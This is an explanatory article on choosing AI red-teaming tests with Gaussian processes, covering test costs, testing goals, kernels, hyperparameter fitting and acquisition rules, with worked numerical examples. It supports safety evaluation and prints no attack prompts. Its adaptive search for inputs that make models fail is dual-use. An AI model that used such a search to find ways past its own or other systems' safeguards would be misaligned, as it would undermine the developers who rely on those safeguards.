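# Choosing Which AI Red-Teaming Tests to Run Next with Gaussian Processes

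## What problem does choosing the next test solve?

AI red teaming is the practice of probing an AI model for behavior that its developer wants to prevent, such as giving dangerous instructions or, in an agent with access to tools, taking destructive actions. A tester sends an input to the target model, and a judge scores the response. Each test takes time and money, so testers can try only a small fraction of the inputs they could think of. The problem is to choose the next test using the results so far. Statisticians and engineers have worked on versions of this problem since the 1950s. One family of methods uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of an untested input and estimates how uncertain that prediction is.

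Red teaming can be treated as a kind of measurement. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes the target model's behavior as an unknown function f. It takes an input x, which can be a prompt, a whole conversation or a task for an agent, and returns a number f(x), such as the severity of an unsafe response. There is no known formula for f, so the only way to learn its value at x is to run x on the target model and have a judge score the response. The judge may be a person, a simple classifier or another language model. If the score reaches a stated threshold, λ, the response is a failure. Each score is a noisy measurement of f(x), because the same prompt can draw different responses on different runs.

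Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, add two cautions. First, the target is a model together with its settings, such as the system prompt and sampling temperature, and changing a setting can change f. Second, the judge is an imperfect stand-in for the definition of harm the tester cares about. A search guided by the judge's scores will find whatever the judge scores highly, including outputs it scores highly by mistake.

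### What a test costs

Running an agent through a task over many turns costs more than asking a chatbot a single question, and several recent evaluations give figures. *Risky-Bench* (2026) tests the safety of agents that help with everyday tasks, and *SecProbe* (2026) tests coding agents on security flaws. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 post from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers long hacking exercises that the institute and the security company Irregular each ran. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects the costs of public benchmarks, including the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and PaperBench, in which an agent has to replicate a machine learning paper from scratch. Where the source gives only a total, the last column below is calculated by division.

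| Evaluation | Size and total cost | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| *Risky-Bench* | about 1,000 runs per model, $50 to $500 per model | 5 to 50 cents |
| *SecProbe* | 353 tasks, nine models, two agent frameworks, about $5,000 | about 79 cents |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | 21,730 runs, about $40,000 | about $1.84 |
| AISI hacking tasks | up to 50 million tokens (word fragments) per run | about $10 on average, under $60 at most |
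| Irregular hacking tasks | up to 1,000 turns per run | under $1 to nearly $100 |
| PaperBench | 20 papers, about $8,000 before grading | about $400, plus grading |

Some of these costs are probably too low. *Risky-Bench* puts Claude Haiku 4.5 at $500, but multiplying its token counts by its listed prices gives about $1,050. *SecProbe* and *Risky-Bench* also report estimates, not billed amounts. Most of the totals cover only one run of each task. Running each task eight times to measure how reliably an agent behaves would raise the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard from $40,000 to roughly $320,000.

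Grading a run can cost more than the run itself. Grading one PaperBench replication costs $66 with a small model as judge and about $830 with the larger model o1, which is twice the price of the run. Human effort is harder to price, but a public red-teaming competition gives an idea of the amount involved. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648, or about one in 31, succeeded. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) guesses that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities costs "on the order of millions of dollars per year".

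Testers can save money by stopping the agent early in each test, but this is risky. Agents solved about 8% of the institute's hacking tasks only when the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would take, so a cap cuts off the longest tasks first. A tester looking for dangerous capabilities would then lose the results that matter most. Testers can also use fewer tasks. Researchers have cut fixed question sets by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models, but agent benchmarks have allowed only a factor of 2 to 3.5. The remaining option is to spend the same money on better-chosen tests.

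### What random testing buys

Suppose 1% of the inputs in a large collection make the target model fail. A tester who draws 300 of them at random will find three failures on average. At $10 per run, this costs $3,000, or $1,000 per failure. The number of failures also varies considerably between samples, and the chance of finding none is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to claims of safety. If a model's true failure rate is 1%, a tester needs 299 independent tests to keep the chance of seeing no failures below 5%. The number of tests needed grows in inverse proportion to the failure rate. A rate of 1 in 1,000 calls for about 3,000 tests, and 1 in 100,000 calls for about 300,000, which would cost $3 million at $10 each. Kaur takes 100,000 tests as the upper limit of what is feasible. Suppose a model has one of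 two possible failure rates, one half the other. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 tests without a failure will not halve the odds that the model has the higher rate.

Those limits apply when every test has the same fixed chance of failing, and Kaur says the most important open question about them is how well adaptive testing performs on rare harms. Adaptive testing might help because random testing ignores what the inputs have in common. If the fortieth test fails, the tester draws the forty-first as if the fortieth had passed. But if prompts with the same topic or structure tend to fail together, the tester can search near a failure for others and treat a region with a run of passes as less promising. The method depends on whether similar prompts do tend to fail together, which has to be checked empirically.

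The gain is usually measured by lift, the failure rate among the selected tests divided by the rate under random selection. If a selection method finds 15 failures in 300 tests where random testing would find three, its lift is 5 and each failure costs $200 instead of $1,000. Lift is highest when every selected test fails, so it can't exceed 100 if the failure rate under random selection is 1%, or 3.3 if that rate is 30%. At 30%, random testing already finds failures faster than most teams can fix them.

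### Three goals that call for different tests

So far "better" has meant "more failures", but testers want different things from a budget.

One goal is to find the worst failure, the input with the highest f(x). This suits a developer who needs to know how bad failures can get, since a single example is enough to show that. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes two closely related goals from the testing of cars and aircraft. The goal of falsification is to find any input that breaks a safety requirement, however mildly. The goal of most-likely failure analysis is to find the failure that the real environment is most likely to produce, so the tester needs a probability for every input as well as a score.

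Another goal is to find many distinct failures, spread over the whole set of inputs where f(x) is at least λ. A search for the worst case serves this goal badly. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored. In red teaming, this would mean fifty rewordings of the same successful prompt, which count as fifty failures but give the developer only one problem to fix. A tester with this goal therefore has to decide what makes two failures different, which a search for the maximum doesn't require.

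The third goal is to estimate the failure rate, the probability that f(x) reaches λ when x comes from a stated distribution of inputs. (A related goal is to estimate the average severity, the mean of f over the same distribution.) The rate depends on which distribution is used. The 3% success rate in the prompt-injection competition comes from motivated people trying to break agents, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use. Choosing tests in order to find failures also biases the rate, so the tester with 15 failures in 300 selected tests has not measured a failure rate of 5%. Selective testing can still yield an estimate if the tester corrects for the selection. Random sampling avoids this bias, but the estimate is rough. Three failures in 300 random tests are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 2.9%, at the 95% confidence level.

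### Test, fit, choose, repeat

Methods for choosing tests follow the same loop. In the simplest case, the tester starts with a prompt pool, which is a fixed collection of candidate inputs, and computes an embedding of each one. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents a text or image so that similar items lie close together. The tester needs embeddings because a formula cannot measure the distance between two raw sentences.

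1. Test. The tester runs a small first batch on the target model, usually a random or evenly spread one, and the judge scores the responses.
2. Fit. The tester fits a surrogate to all the scores so far. A surrogate is a cheap statistical model that stands in for f and predicts the score of any input in the pool.
3. Choose. An acquisition function, a rule that turns the surrogate's predictions into a rating of how useful each test would be, ranks the untested inputs. The highest-rated one goes next.
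4. Repeat. The new score joins the data, the tester refits the surrogate, and the loop continues until the budget runs out.

The Gaussian process is the standard surrogate for this purpose because it supplies an uncertainty with every prediction, which many acquisition functions need. The loop is worthwhile only if the surrogate takes far fewer resources than the tests it saves. In *Chapter 1 Historical Perspective* of a textbook on surrogates, Gramacy asks what good a surrogate is "if it's more work than the original simulation". Fitting a Gaussian process to a few hundred results takes seconds, so the surrogate easily meets this condition when each agent run costs $10. The difference is much smaller for chatbot prompts with an automatic judge.

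The acquisition function encodes the tester's goal. Suppose, as an invented example, that scores run from 0 to 1, scores of 0.5 or more count as failures, and the budget covers one more test. The first candidate is a close variant of the worst failure so far, and the surrogate predicts 0.9 for it with little uncertainty. The second is a prompt on an untested topic, with a prediction of 0.5 and wide uncertainty. The third is an ordinary user question, similar to thousands of others in the pool, with a prediction of 0.1. A tester looking for the worst failure would probably run the variant, while one looking for distinct failures would probably choose the untested topic. A tester estimating the failure rate may well choose the ordinary question, because its result shifts the predictions for thousands of inputs.

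The same loop can also be used to rank agents. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) use a version in which an algorithm chooses a task and two agents to compare in each round, then updates the ranking. One of the most reliable methods they tested was Elo, the chess rating system, with both tasks and agents drawn uniformly at random. Selecting tasks actively did help when rankings on individual tasks differed strongly from the overall ranking. Although this work was not about finding failures, it gives a reason not to credit the selection rule with gains that a decent model would also achieve with random data.

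### Where the method comes from

The mathematics began in South African gold mines, where Danie Krige developed methods of spatial prediction in 1951, according to the blog history *From Obscurity to Ubiquity*. Boreholes are expensive, but nearby rock tends to hold similar amounts of ore, so a few samples can be used to map the ground between them. Geologists came to call the technique kriging, and it is essentially what statisticians now call Gaussian process regression.

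In 1956, Dennis Lindley proposed rating an experiment by the information it should yield. This became the basis of Bayesian experimental design, in which the researcher picks the experiment with the greatest expected value. Bayesian optimization uses a surrogate to look for the highest value of a function that is slow or costly to evaluate, using few evaluations. Frazier's *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (2018) traces it to Harold Kushner's work in 1964 and to that of Jonas Mockus and Antanas Žilinskas in the 1970s. It stayed fairly obscure until 1998, when Donald Jones, Matthias Schonlau and William Welch published an efficient version for engineering simulations. By then, engineers had been fitting fast approximate models to slow computer codes for some time, and the word "surrogate" comes from them. As Gramacy recounts, they borrowed their standard model from the kriging literature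 of the 1960s.

Machine learning researchers arrived at a similar loop, called active learning. Labeling was their expensive step, so a program trains on a few labeled examples and then selects the ones that would improve it most for an expert to label. Red teaming is close to this, with a target model and a judge in place of the expert. But the older applications had the great advantage of working with few dimensions. A borehole has two map coordinates and an engineering simulation may have a handful of settings, while the embedding of a prompt has hundreds of dimensions.

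### Choosing from a pool or writing new inputs

The loop above picks from a fixed pool, so the acquisition function can score every candidate and the failure rate is well defined as the share of the pool that fails. But the tester can't find failures outside the pool.

The alternative is to write new inputs as testing proceeds, usually with a language model. Huang and colleagues do both. To write inputs, their system shows the generator examples that were already hard for the target model and asks for new ones. It samples a topic first because the generator otherwise tends to repeat one kind of failure. *SecProbe* also creates tasks during testing, aiming them at ability levels where it needs more evidence. The paper reports a model cost of about 64 cents to build a new task, less than the average cost of one agent's attempt at it.

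Writing new prompts has a different drawback, which is that there is no complete list to rank or to calculate a failure rate over. If 20% of generated prompts fail, that figure depends on the generator as much as on the target model. One compromise is to generate far more prompts than the budget can test, say 10,000, freeze them as a pool, and use the surrogate to choose the 300 most worth running. The failure rate is then defined over those 10,000 prompts.

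## How does a Gaussian process predict untested inputs?

A Gaussian process predicts the score of an untested prompt by treating all the scores as random quantities that vary together. Testing one prompt reduces the uncertainty about the scores of similar prompts, and a high score raises the predictions for them.

### The mean function, the kernel and the posterior

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. A mean function and a kernel specify it completely. The mean function, m(x), gives the score expected at x before any testing. The kernel, k(x, x′), gives the covariance between the scores at x and x′, which is their correlation multiplied by their two standard deviations. Setting x′ equal to x gives the prior variance, which is the variance of the score at x before any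 testing.

The textbook chapter *Gaussian Processes* notes that a Gaussian process on a finite set of inputs is a multivariate normal distribution. A fixed pool of 10,000 prompts therefore needs only 10,000 means and a 10,000-by-10,000 table of covariances.

Now suppose the tester has run n prompts and collected their scores in a list y. The standard model assumes that each score is f(x) plus a normally distributed error with variance σ², which stands for variation between runs and inconsistency in the judge. Conditioning on these scores gives a new normal distribution for f at each input x, called the posterior:

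Posterior mean = m(x) + kₓᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − m)

Posterior variance = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ kₓ

Here kₓ is the list of covariances between x and the n tested prompts, K is the n-by-n table of covariances among the tested prompts, and m is the list of their prior means. I is the identity matrix, so adding σ²I to K adds the noise variance σ² to each diagonal entry.

The term y − m is the difference between each score and the score expected before testing. Multiplying by the inverse matrix discounts these differences for noise and for overlap between tests. For example, fifty rewordings of one prompt count roughly as one prompt measured fifty times. Multiplying by kₓ then applies the discounted differences to the prediction at x, weighting each by how strongly the score at x varies with the score at the tested prompt. In the variance formula, the subtracted term is the uncertainty that the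 tests have removed.

### A worked example with four prompts

Suppose every prompt has a prior mean of 0.2 and a prior variance of 0.09 (a standard deviation of 0.30), and the noise variance is 0.01. The tester has run prompt A, which scored 0.9, and prompt B, which scored 0.1. The correlation between A and B under the kernel is 0.1. Prompts C and D are untested. C correlates with A at 0.8 and with B at 0.2, and D correlates with neither.

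The matrix K + σ²I has 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10 on its diagonal and 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009 off it. C's covariances are 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.072 with A and 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.018 with B. Multiplying these by the inverse matrix gives a weight of 0.710 for A and 0.116 for B. A scored 0.7 above the prior mean and B scored 0.1 below it, so for C:

Mean = 0.2 + 0.710 × 0.7 + 0.116 × (−0.1) ≈ 0.69

Variance = 0.09 − (0.710 × 0.072 + 0.116 × 0.018) ≈ 0.037

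The standard deviation for C is the square root of 0.037, or about 0.19. D has zero covariance with both tests, so its prediction stays at 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.30. If a score of 0.5 or higher counts as a failure, the predicted probability of failure is 83% for C and 16% for D.

Nearly all of the information about C comes from A. Without B, the prediction for C would be 0.70, and its standard deviation would rise only slightly, from 0.19 to about 0.20. The 0.19 is the standard deviation of f(C), the underlying score. A single new measurement of C would also include noise, so its standard deviation would be √(0.037 + 0.01), or about 0.22.

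### Uncertainty depends on where the tests were

The scores y appear in the formula for the mean but not the one for the variance. If A had scored 0.2 instead of 0.9, C's prediction would drop from 0.69 to 0.19, but its standard deviation would remain 0.19. With fixed kernel settings, the posterior variance depends only on which prompts the tester ran and how noisy the scores are.

Before running C, the tester can therefore calculate that the test will cut its standard deviation from 0.19 to 0.09, whatever the score. Huang and colleagues use this property when they estimate average performance. Their rule for choosing tests depends only on the variance, so they can choose a whole batch in advance and run it in parallel.

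The drawback is that surprising results do not increase the model's uncertainty. Two neighboring prompts with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 suggest that f changes abruptly in that region, yet the model's variance there is the same as if both had scored 0.9. *Gaussian process interpolation with conformal prediction* (2024) explains that the usual way to make the variance depend on the results is to fit the kernel settings to the data.

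### Three common kernels

The example simply assumed its correlations. In practice they come from a kernel formula, and many kernels depend only on r, the distance between two inputs. The squared-exponential kernel is

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−r² / 2ℓ²)

where s² is the prior variance and ℓ is the length scale, which fixes how far apart two inputs can be and still inform each other. Under this formula, a correlation of 0.8 like that between A and C means a distance of about two-thirds of a length scale. Some authors leave out the 2, so length scales from different papers are not always comparable.

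The squared-exponential kernel assumes that f is extremely smooth. Matérn kernels relax this assumption through an extra parameter, ν. With ν = 1/2, the kernel is s² exp(−r/ℓ), which allows jagged functions. The functions are smooth when ν = 5/2, but less so than under the squared exponential. The table shows each kernel's correlations at different distances.

| Distance between inputs | Squared exponential | Matérn, ν = 5/2 | Matérn, ν = 1/2 |
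|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 length scales | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.905 |
| 1 length scale | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 2 length scales | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 3 length scales | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The choice of kernel matters most for near neighbors. Under the squared exponential, a prompt a tenth of a length scale from a tested one is almost certain to behave the same way. That is a risky assumption if a small change of wording can turn a refusal into compliance. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) tests an aircraft's runway detector using the ν = 1/2 kernel, because it allows more variation between neighboring inputs. *How Bayesian Should Bayesian Optimisation Be?* (De Ath, Everson and Fieldsend, 2021) uses ν = 5/2, a common default in Bayesian optimization. A kernel can also have a separate length scale for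 each input dimension, but with an embedding this means fitting hundreds of length scales.

The linear kernel works differently. It takes a list of d features for each input, φ(x), which could be an embedding, and multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

k(x, x′) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x′)

A Gaussian process with mean m(x) and covariance φ(x)ᵀφ(x′) is equivalent to linear regression with a normal prior on the weights. The regression model is f(x) = m(x) + wᵀφ(x), where w is a list of d unknown weights, each with an independent normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance between f(x) and f(x′) is φ(x)ᵀ E[wwᵀ] φ(x′), which equals φ(x)ᵀφ(x′) because this prior makes E[wwᵀ] the identity matrix. Any set of scores is jointly normal, since each score is m(x) plus a weighted sum of the same normal variables. Bayesian linear regression is therefore a special case of a Gaussian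 process, as Gundersen (2019) notes in *Gaussian Process Regression with Code Snippets*. In the standard textbook, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, Rasmussen and Williams (2006) call these two descriptions the weight-space view and the function-space view.

A linear kernel needs no length scale, but it can only represent scores that rise or fall in a straight line with each feature. Its posterior variance can also shrink too early. Once the tests cover all d directions of the feature space, the variance is small across most of the pool, even if the true relationship is curved.

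### Fitting the kernel settings

The tester rarely knows the length scale, prior variance or noise variance in advance. The usual approach is to choose the values that make the observed scores most probable, by maximizing the log marginal likelihood:

log p(y) = −½ (y − m)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(y − m) − ½ log |K + σ²I| − (n/2) log 2π

"Marginal" means averaged over all the functions that the Gaussian process allows. In a Cambridge lecture, *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters* (2022), Rasmussen interprets the first term as data fit and the second as a penalty for complexity. A short length scale improves the fit by letting the function bend to match almost any scores, but the model then has to spread its probability over more possible scores, so the penalty rises. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes the best setting as the one just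 expressive enough to fit the data.

With few tests, this balance can be close to a coin toss. Suppose the correlations in the worked example came from a squared-exponential kernel, and change only the length scale:

| Length scale | Prediction for C | Standard deviation | Likelihood of A's and B's scores, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the original | 0.46 | 0.28 | 1.08 |
| Original | 0.69 | 0.19 | 1 |
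| Twice the original | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.33 |

The original length scale and half of it fit the two scores almost equally well, but C's chance of being a failure is 83% under one and 44% under the other. Because A and B scored so differently, the likelihood keeps rising as the length scale shrinks to zero. At that point every prompt is unrelated to every other, so the scores for A and B provide no information about C.

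Two tests are an extreme case, but larger samples have the same problem. Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Brittleness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Optimization*, give three reasons why these fits are brittle. The theory that supports maximum likelihood assumes plentiful data. The likelihood surface often has several peaks and flat stretches, where an optimizer can get stuck. And even when a kernel's best settings have a high likelihood, the kernel itself may be a poor choice. On one engineering problem, many of their runs with a popular library's default settings learned little more than the average of the data.

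### Why the fitted uncertainty is often too small

Even when the optimizer finds the highest peak, the posterior variance is calculated as if the fitted settings were true. It includes uncertainty about f under one length scale but not uncertainty about the length scale itself. *Optimal compromise between incompatible conditional probability distributions* (2017) found that, in simulations with three inputs and 30 tests, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 88% to 90% of the time. These conditions were favorable because the simulated functions came from the same kernel family that the model used. Coverage is likely to be lower for a tester with ten or twenty prompts and a guessed kernel.

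The same paper reports that coverage on a standard test function with ten inputs and 100 tests was 87% when the test locations were random, but only 74% when they were spread as far apart as possible. Without close pairs, the data give little information about how quickly the function changes over short distances. An evenly spread first batch covers the pool well, but adding a few near-duplicates would help to fit the length scale.

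More data does not always make a Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates reliable. In *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, Pion and Vazquez (2025) found that maximum likelihood gave accurate predictions but poorly calibrated uncertainty on a two-input function with 150 tests. They also review a proof that, for squared-exponential kernels with a fitted length scale, the coverage of some intervals can fall toward zero for a large class of functions as data accumulate. Intervals can also be too wide when the kernel is wrong.

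The most direct remedy is to average the predictions over many plausible settings, weighting each by how well it explains the data. In the 30-test simulations, this restored coverage to 94% or 95%, with intervals about 8% to 16% longer than the true settings would have given. *Approximate Inference for Fully Bayesian Gaussian Process Regression* (Lalchand and Rasmussen, 2019) compared averaging with a single best fit on four real data sets. Averaging reduced the typical prediction error by 11% to 44% on three of them and made no difference on the fourth, which was nearly linear. However, averaging requires many more fits, and better uncertainty estimates do not always improve the search. When De Ath and colleagues tried it in Bayesian optimization, averaging gave its best results on noise-free problems, and the differences between methods shrank as noise increased, which matters here because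 scores from an AI model are usually noisy.

Precautions that need less computation include putting a prior on the settings, which keeps the fit from settling on absurd values, and starting the optimizer from many points. Johnson and colleagues use 16 starts by default. Pion and Vazquez instead keep the predictions unchanged and rescale the uncertainty afterward, using the errors the model makes when it predicts each test from the others. If red teamers have results from earlier models, they can fit the kernel settings to those, as Huang and colleagues do, so they don't have to learn a length scale from the first ten tests of a new model.

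### When each test is only a pass or a fail

The formulas so far assume normally distributed errors, but many judges return only a pass or a fail. The simplest option is to code a failure as 1 and a pass as 0 and use the same formulas. The calculation stays exact and needs no extra computation, and the posterior mean serves as a rough failure probability. But the mean can fall below 0 or rise above 1. The standard model also assumes the same noise variance for every prompt, whereas the variance of a pass/fail result is p(1 − p), where p is the failure probability. This is 0.25 for a prompt that fails half the time and about 0.01 for one that fails 1% of the time.

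Moss and colleagues keep predictions between 0 and 1 with a logit transform. They replace results of 0 and 1 with ε and 1 − ε, where ε is a small number, because the log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite. They then fit the Gaussian process to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), divided by a constant that sets the steepness of the curve. Reversing the transform turns each prediction back into a probability. This takes no more computation than the plain approach, but the tester has to choose ε, which affects the fit. With a steepness constant of 1, an ε of 0.01 turns results of 0 and 1 into −4.6 and 4.6, and an ε of 0.001 turns them into −6.9 and 6.9. Moss and colleagues also set the prior mean of the log-odds to zero, which amounts to a 50% failure probability for untested inputs. A prior mean of −4.6 would better suit a red teamer who expects 1% of prompts to fail.

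When every result is a pass or a fail, the transform only replaces 0 and 1 with two other values, so with matching settings it ranks candidates by predicted score in the same order as the 0-and-1 coding does. The transform matters when scores are graded between 0 and 1, because it stretches the ends of the scale.

Gaussian process classification models the pass/fail outcome directly. It places a Gaussian process on a hidden function, passes that function through an S-shaped curve to get a failure probability, and treats each result as a coin flip weighted by that probability. This handles the noise correctly, but the posterior is no longer normal and has no exact formula. A tester can approximate it with a normal distribution, as the Laplace approximation does by centering one on the posterior's peak. Finding the peak takes several rounds of calculation, each as large as an ordinary fit.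 Drawing many random samples from the posterior is more accurate but slower. In a related problem with extreme outliers, *Gaussian Processes* reports excellent agreement between the Laplace approximation and 100,000 samples, with several orders of magnitude less computation for the approximation. Classification also makes the variance depend on the results, so a tester can no longer calculate it exactly for a batch in advance.

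As with ordinary scores, the kernel settings can still cause errors. *Pseudo-Marginal Bayesian Inference for Gaussian Processes* (2013) found that averaging a classifier's predictions over many possible settings gave better uncertainty estimates than using one optimized set.

Johnson and colleagues use a shortcut that converts class labels into targets for ordinary regression, with a noise level that depends on the label. This keeps the exact formulas but requires one Gaussian process per class and a setting for how far to trust each label. In an example with 14 points, a low value of this setting made the predicted probabilities follow the labels sharply, with uncertainty growing mainly in the gaps between them. A higher value moved the probabilities toward the middle. They also found that likelihood did not reliably identify the best kernel for classification. On a data set of faults in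 steel plates, the kernel with the worst likelihood gave the best-calibrated probabilities.

### Computing cost

Inverting the n-by-n matrix K + σ²I, or solving the equivalent equations, takes the most computation. The work grows with the cube of the number of tests, so doubling the tests multiplies it by eight. Memory grows with the square. For 300 tests the calculation takes about 27 million basic operations, which a laptop can do easily. For 10,000 tests it takes about a trillion. Just storing the matrix for the 271,588 attempts in the prompt-injection competition would take roughly 590 gigabytes. Fitting the settings repeats the inversion at every optimizer step from every starting point.

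The crudest way to reduce the computation is to fit the model to a subset of the data. This works if many tests are near-duplicates, but it discards results the tester has already collected. Sparse approximations use all the data but summarize it through m representative inputs, called inducing points. This reduces the work to roughly nm² for n tests. With 10,000 tests and 200 inducing points, that is about 2,500 times less work than the full calculation. The summary tends to smooth over fine detail, so the model may miss a small, isolated cluster of failures.

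Low-rank updates avoid repeating the full calculation after each test. Each new result adds one row and one column to the matrix, and updating the existing solution takes on the order of n² operations instead of n³. This works only while the kernel settings stay fixed, so a tester might update the solution after every test and refit the settings every twenty tests.

With a linear kernel, the tester can work with the d feature weights instead of the n tests. Huang and colleagues note that the computation then scales with d³ instead of n³, and that adding each new result takes only d² operations. This saves computation only when there are more tests than features. With 300 tests and an embedding of 768 numbers, the ordinary formula requires less computation.

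## How is the next test chosen?

Most acquisition functions rate an untested prompt using its predicted score, μ, and the standard deviation of that prediction, σ. The many acquisition functions often rank prompts differently because they serve different goals.

Take prompts C and D from the worked example and add a third untested prompt, E, with a prediction of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10. C resembles a known failure, D is unlike anything tested, and E sits exactly on the failure threshold, λ = 0.5. The best score so far, b, is prompt A's 0.9. In the table, p is the predicted probability that a candidate's score reaches λ. (It is 84% for C, a point higher than before, because the table starts from rounded figures.)

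| Rule | Rating | C (0.69 ± 0.19) | D (0.20 ± 0.30) | E (0.50 ± 0.10) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum variance | σ² | 0.036 | 0.090 | 0.010 | D |
| Expected improvement | average gain over b | 0.013 | 0.001 | below 0.0001 | C |
| Upper confidence bound, weight 2 | μ + 2σ | 1.07 | 0.80 | 0.70 | C |
| Upper confidence bound, weight 5 | μ + 5σ | 1.64 | 1.70 | 1.00 | D |
| Failure probability | p | 84% | 16% | 50% | C |
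| Boundary entropy | −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.00 | E |
| Straddle | 1.96σ − abs(μ − λ) | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.20 | D |

### Learning the whole function

A tester who wants good predictions across the whole pool can use the maximum variance rule, which picks the prompt with the largest σ. A well-known flaw of this rule is that it can favor points that provide little information about the rest. Krause, Singh and Guestrin (2008), in *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes*, illustrate this with temperature sensors in a building. The rule puts the sensors far apart along the walls, where part of the area that each one could inform lies outside the building. In a prompt pool, the same problem arises with unusual prompts, such as a garbled prompt or the only one in its language. With a distance-based kernel, such a prompt keeps its full prior variance until somebody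 tests it, so the rule favors it even though testing it barely improves predictions for the others.

Krause and colleagues instead maximize mutual information, which measures how much the tested locations reveal about the untested ones. Choosing one test at a time, the rating of x is

½ log [σ²(x given the tests so far) / σ²(x given all the other untested prompts)]

The top of the fraction is large when the tests so far reveal little about x. The bottom is small when x is strongly correlated with other untested prompts. For the garbled prompt, both are about equal to the prior variance, so the rating is near zero. A prompt in the middle of an untested cluster might have 0.09 on top and 0.01 on the bottom, which gives a rating of 1.1. Krause and colleagues proved that this greedy selection achieves at least about 63% of the best possible mutual information. In the basic version, the computation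 for each selection grows with the fourth power of the pool size, but ignoring small covariances makes it roughly proportional to the pool size.

With fixed kernel settings, neither rule uses the scores to choose the next test. If 1% of the pool fails, a tester who follows either rule will spend most of the budget refining score estimates for harmless prompts.

### Finding the worst case

Expected improvement is the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best score so far, counting a shortfall as zero:

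EI(x) = (μ − b)Φ(z) + σφ(z), where z = (μ − b)/σ

Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and density of a standard normal distribution. Jones, Schonlau and Welch used this rule in their 1998 method for engineering simulations. C's prediction is 0.21 below the best score, but C has a 13% chance of beating that score. D's chance is about 1%. E's prediction is higher than D's, but its uncertainty is so small that its chance is only about 1 in 32,000.

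The rule has trouble with noisy scores, because luck may have inflated b. In the worked example, the surrogate estimates A's underlying score at 0.83, and using that value for b roughly doubles C's expected improvement. A pass/fail judge causes a worse problem, because the first failure already has the maximum score and no later test can exceed it.

The upper confidence bound is a simpler rule that rates each prompt by μ + wσ, an optimistic guess at its score. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) proved guarantees on the rule's long-run performance for Gaussian processes. The weight w sets how much the tester values uncertainty. In the table, the choice moves from C to D once w passes about 4.5, and the tester can't determine from the data which side of 4.5 is right.

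Thompson sampling has no such weight. The tester draws one random function from the posterior and runs the prompt where that function is highest. If C, D and E were independent, C would come first in about 77% of draws, E in 16.5% and D in 6.5%. This balance seems sensible for three prompts, but it depends on the size of the pool. Among 1,000 unrelated prompts like D, the highest drawn value would average about 1.17, so C would rarely come first and most tests would go to prompts about which the surrogate has no information. Drawing a function over 10,000 prompts also takes on the order of a trillion operations, unless the kernel is linear. The tester then only has to draw the d feature weights.

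### Mapping the failure region

A tester who wants to know which prompts fail only needs to know which side of the 0.5 threshold each score falls on. Whether a score is 0.8 or 0.9 makes no difference. Boundary entropy measures the uncertainty about which side a prompt falls on, and it is highest, at one bit, when p is 50%. C and D have the same entropy because a prompt with an 84% chance of failing is as hard to classify as one with a 16% chance.

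This rule can keep choosing E even after many tests. Suppose E's true score is 0.501. Each repeated test shrinks σ, but p can stay close to 50% for a very long time, so E can keep the highest rating. *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) warns that a search based only on classification confidence can get stuck in this way. Bryan, Schneider and colleagues observed the problem in practice in *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries* (2005). They counted the tests each rule needed to classify 99% of points correctly on a wavy function with two inputs. Random selection needed 617 on average, maximum variance needed 207, and entropy had not reached 99% after 10,000. On a similar function with four inputs and a target of 95%, entropy needed 6,121 tests, almost as many as the 6,254 for random selection.

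Bryan and colleagues' own rule, the straddle, needed 106 tests on the first function and 1,265 on the second. It rates each candidate test by 1.96σ − |μ − λ|. The first term is half the width of a 95% interval, so the rating is positive only when that interval contains the threshold. Unlike entropy, the rating falls as σ shrinks, so the search moves on to other inputs. This is why the straddle picks D over E in the table. Multiplying entropy by variance did about as well, with 117 and 1,210 tests. Bryan and colleagues note that the straddle can run too many tests at the edges of the input space, a weakness it shares with maximum variance.

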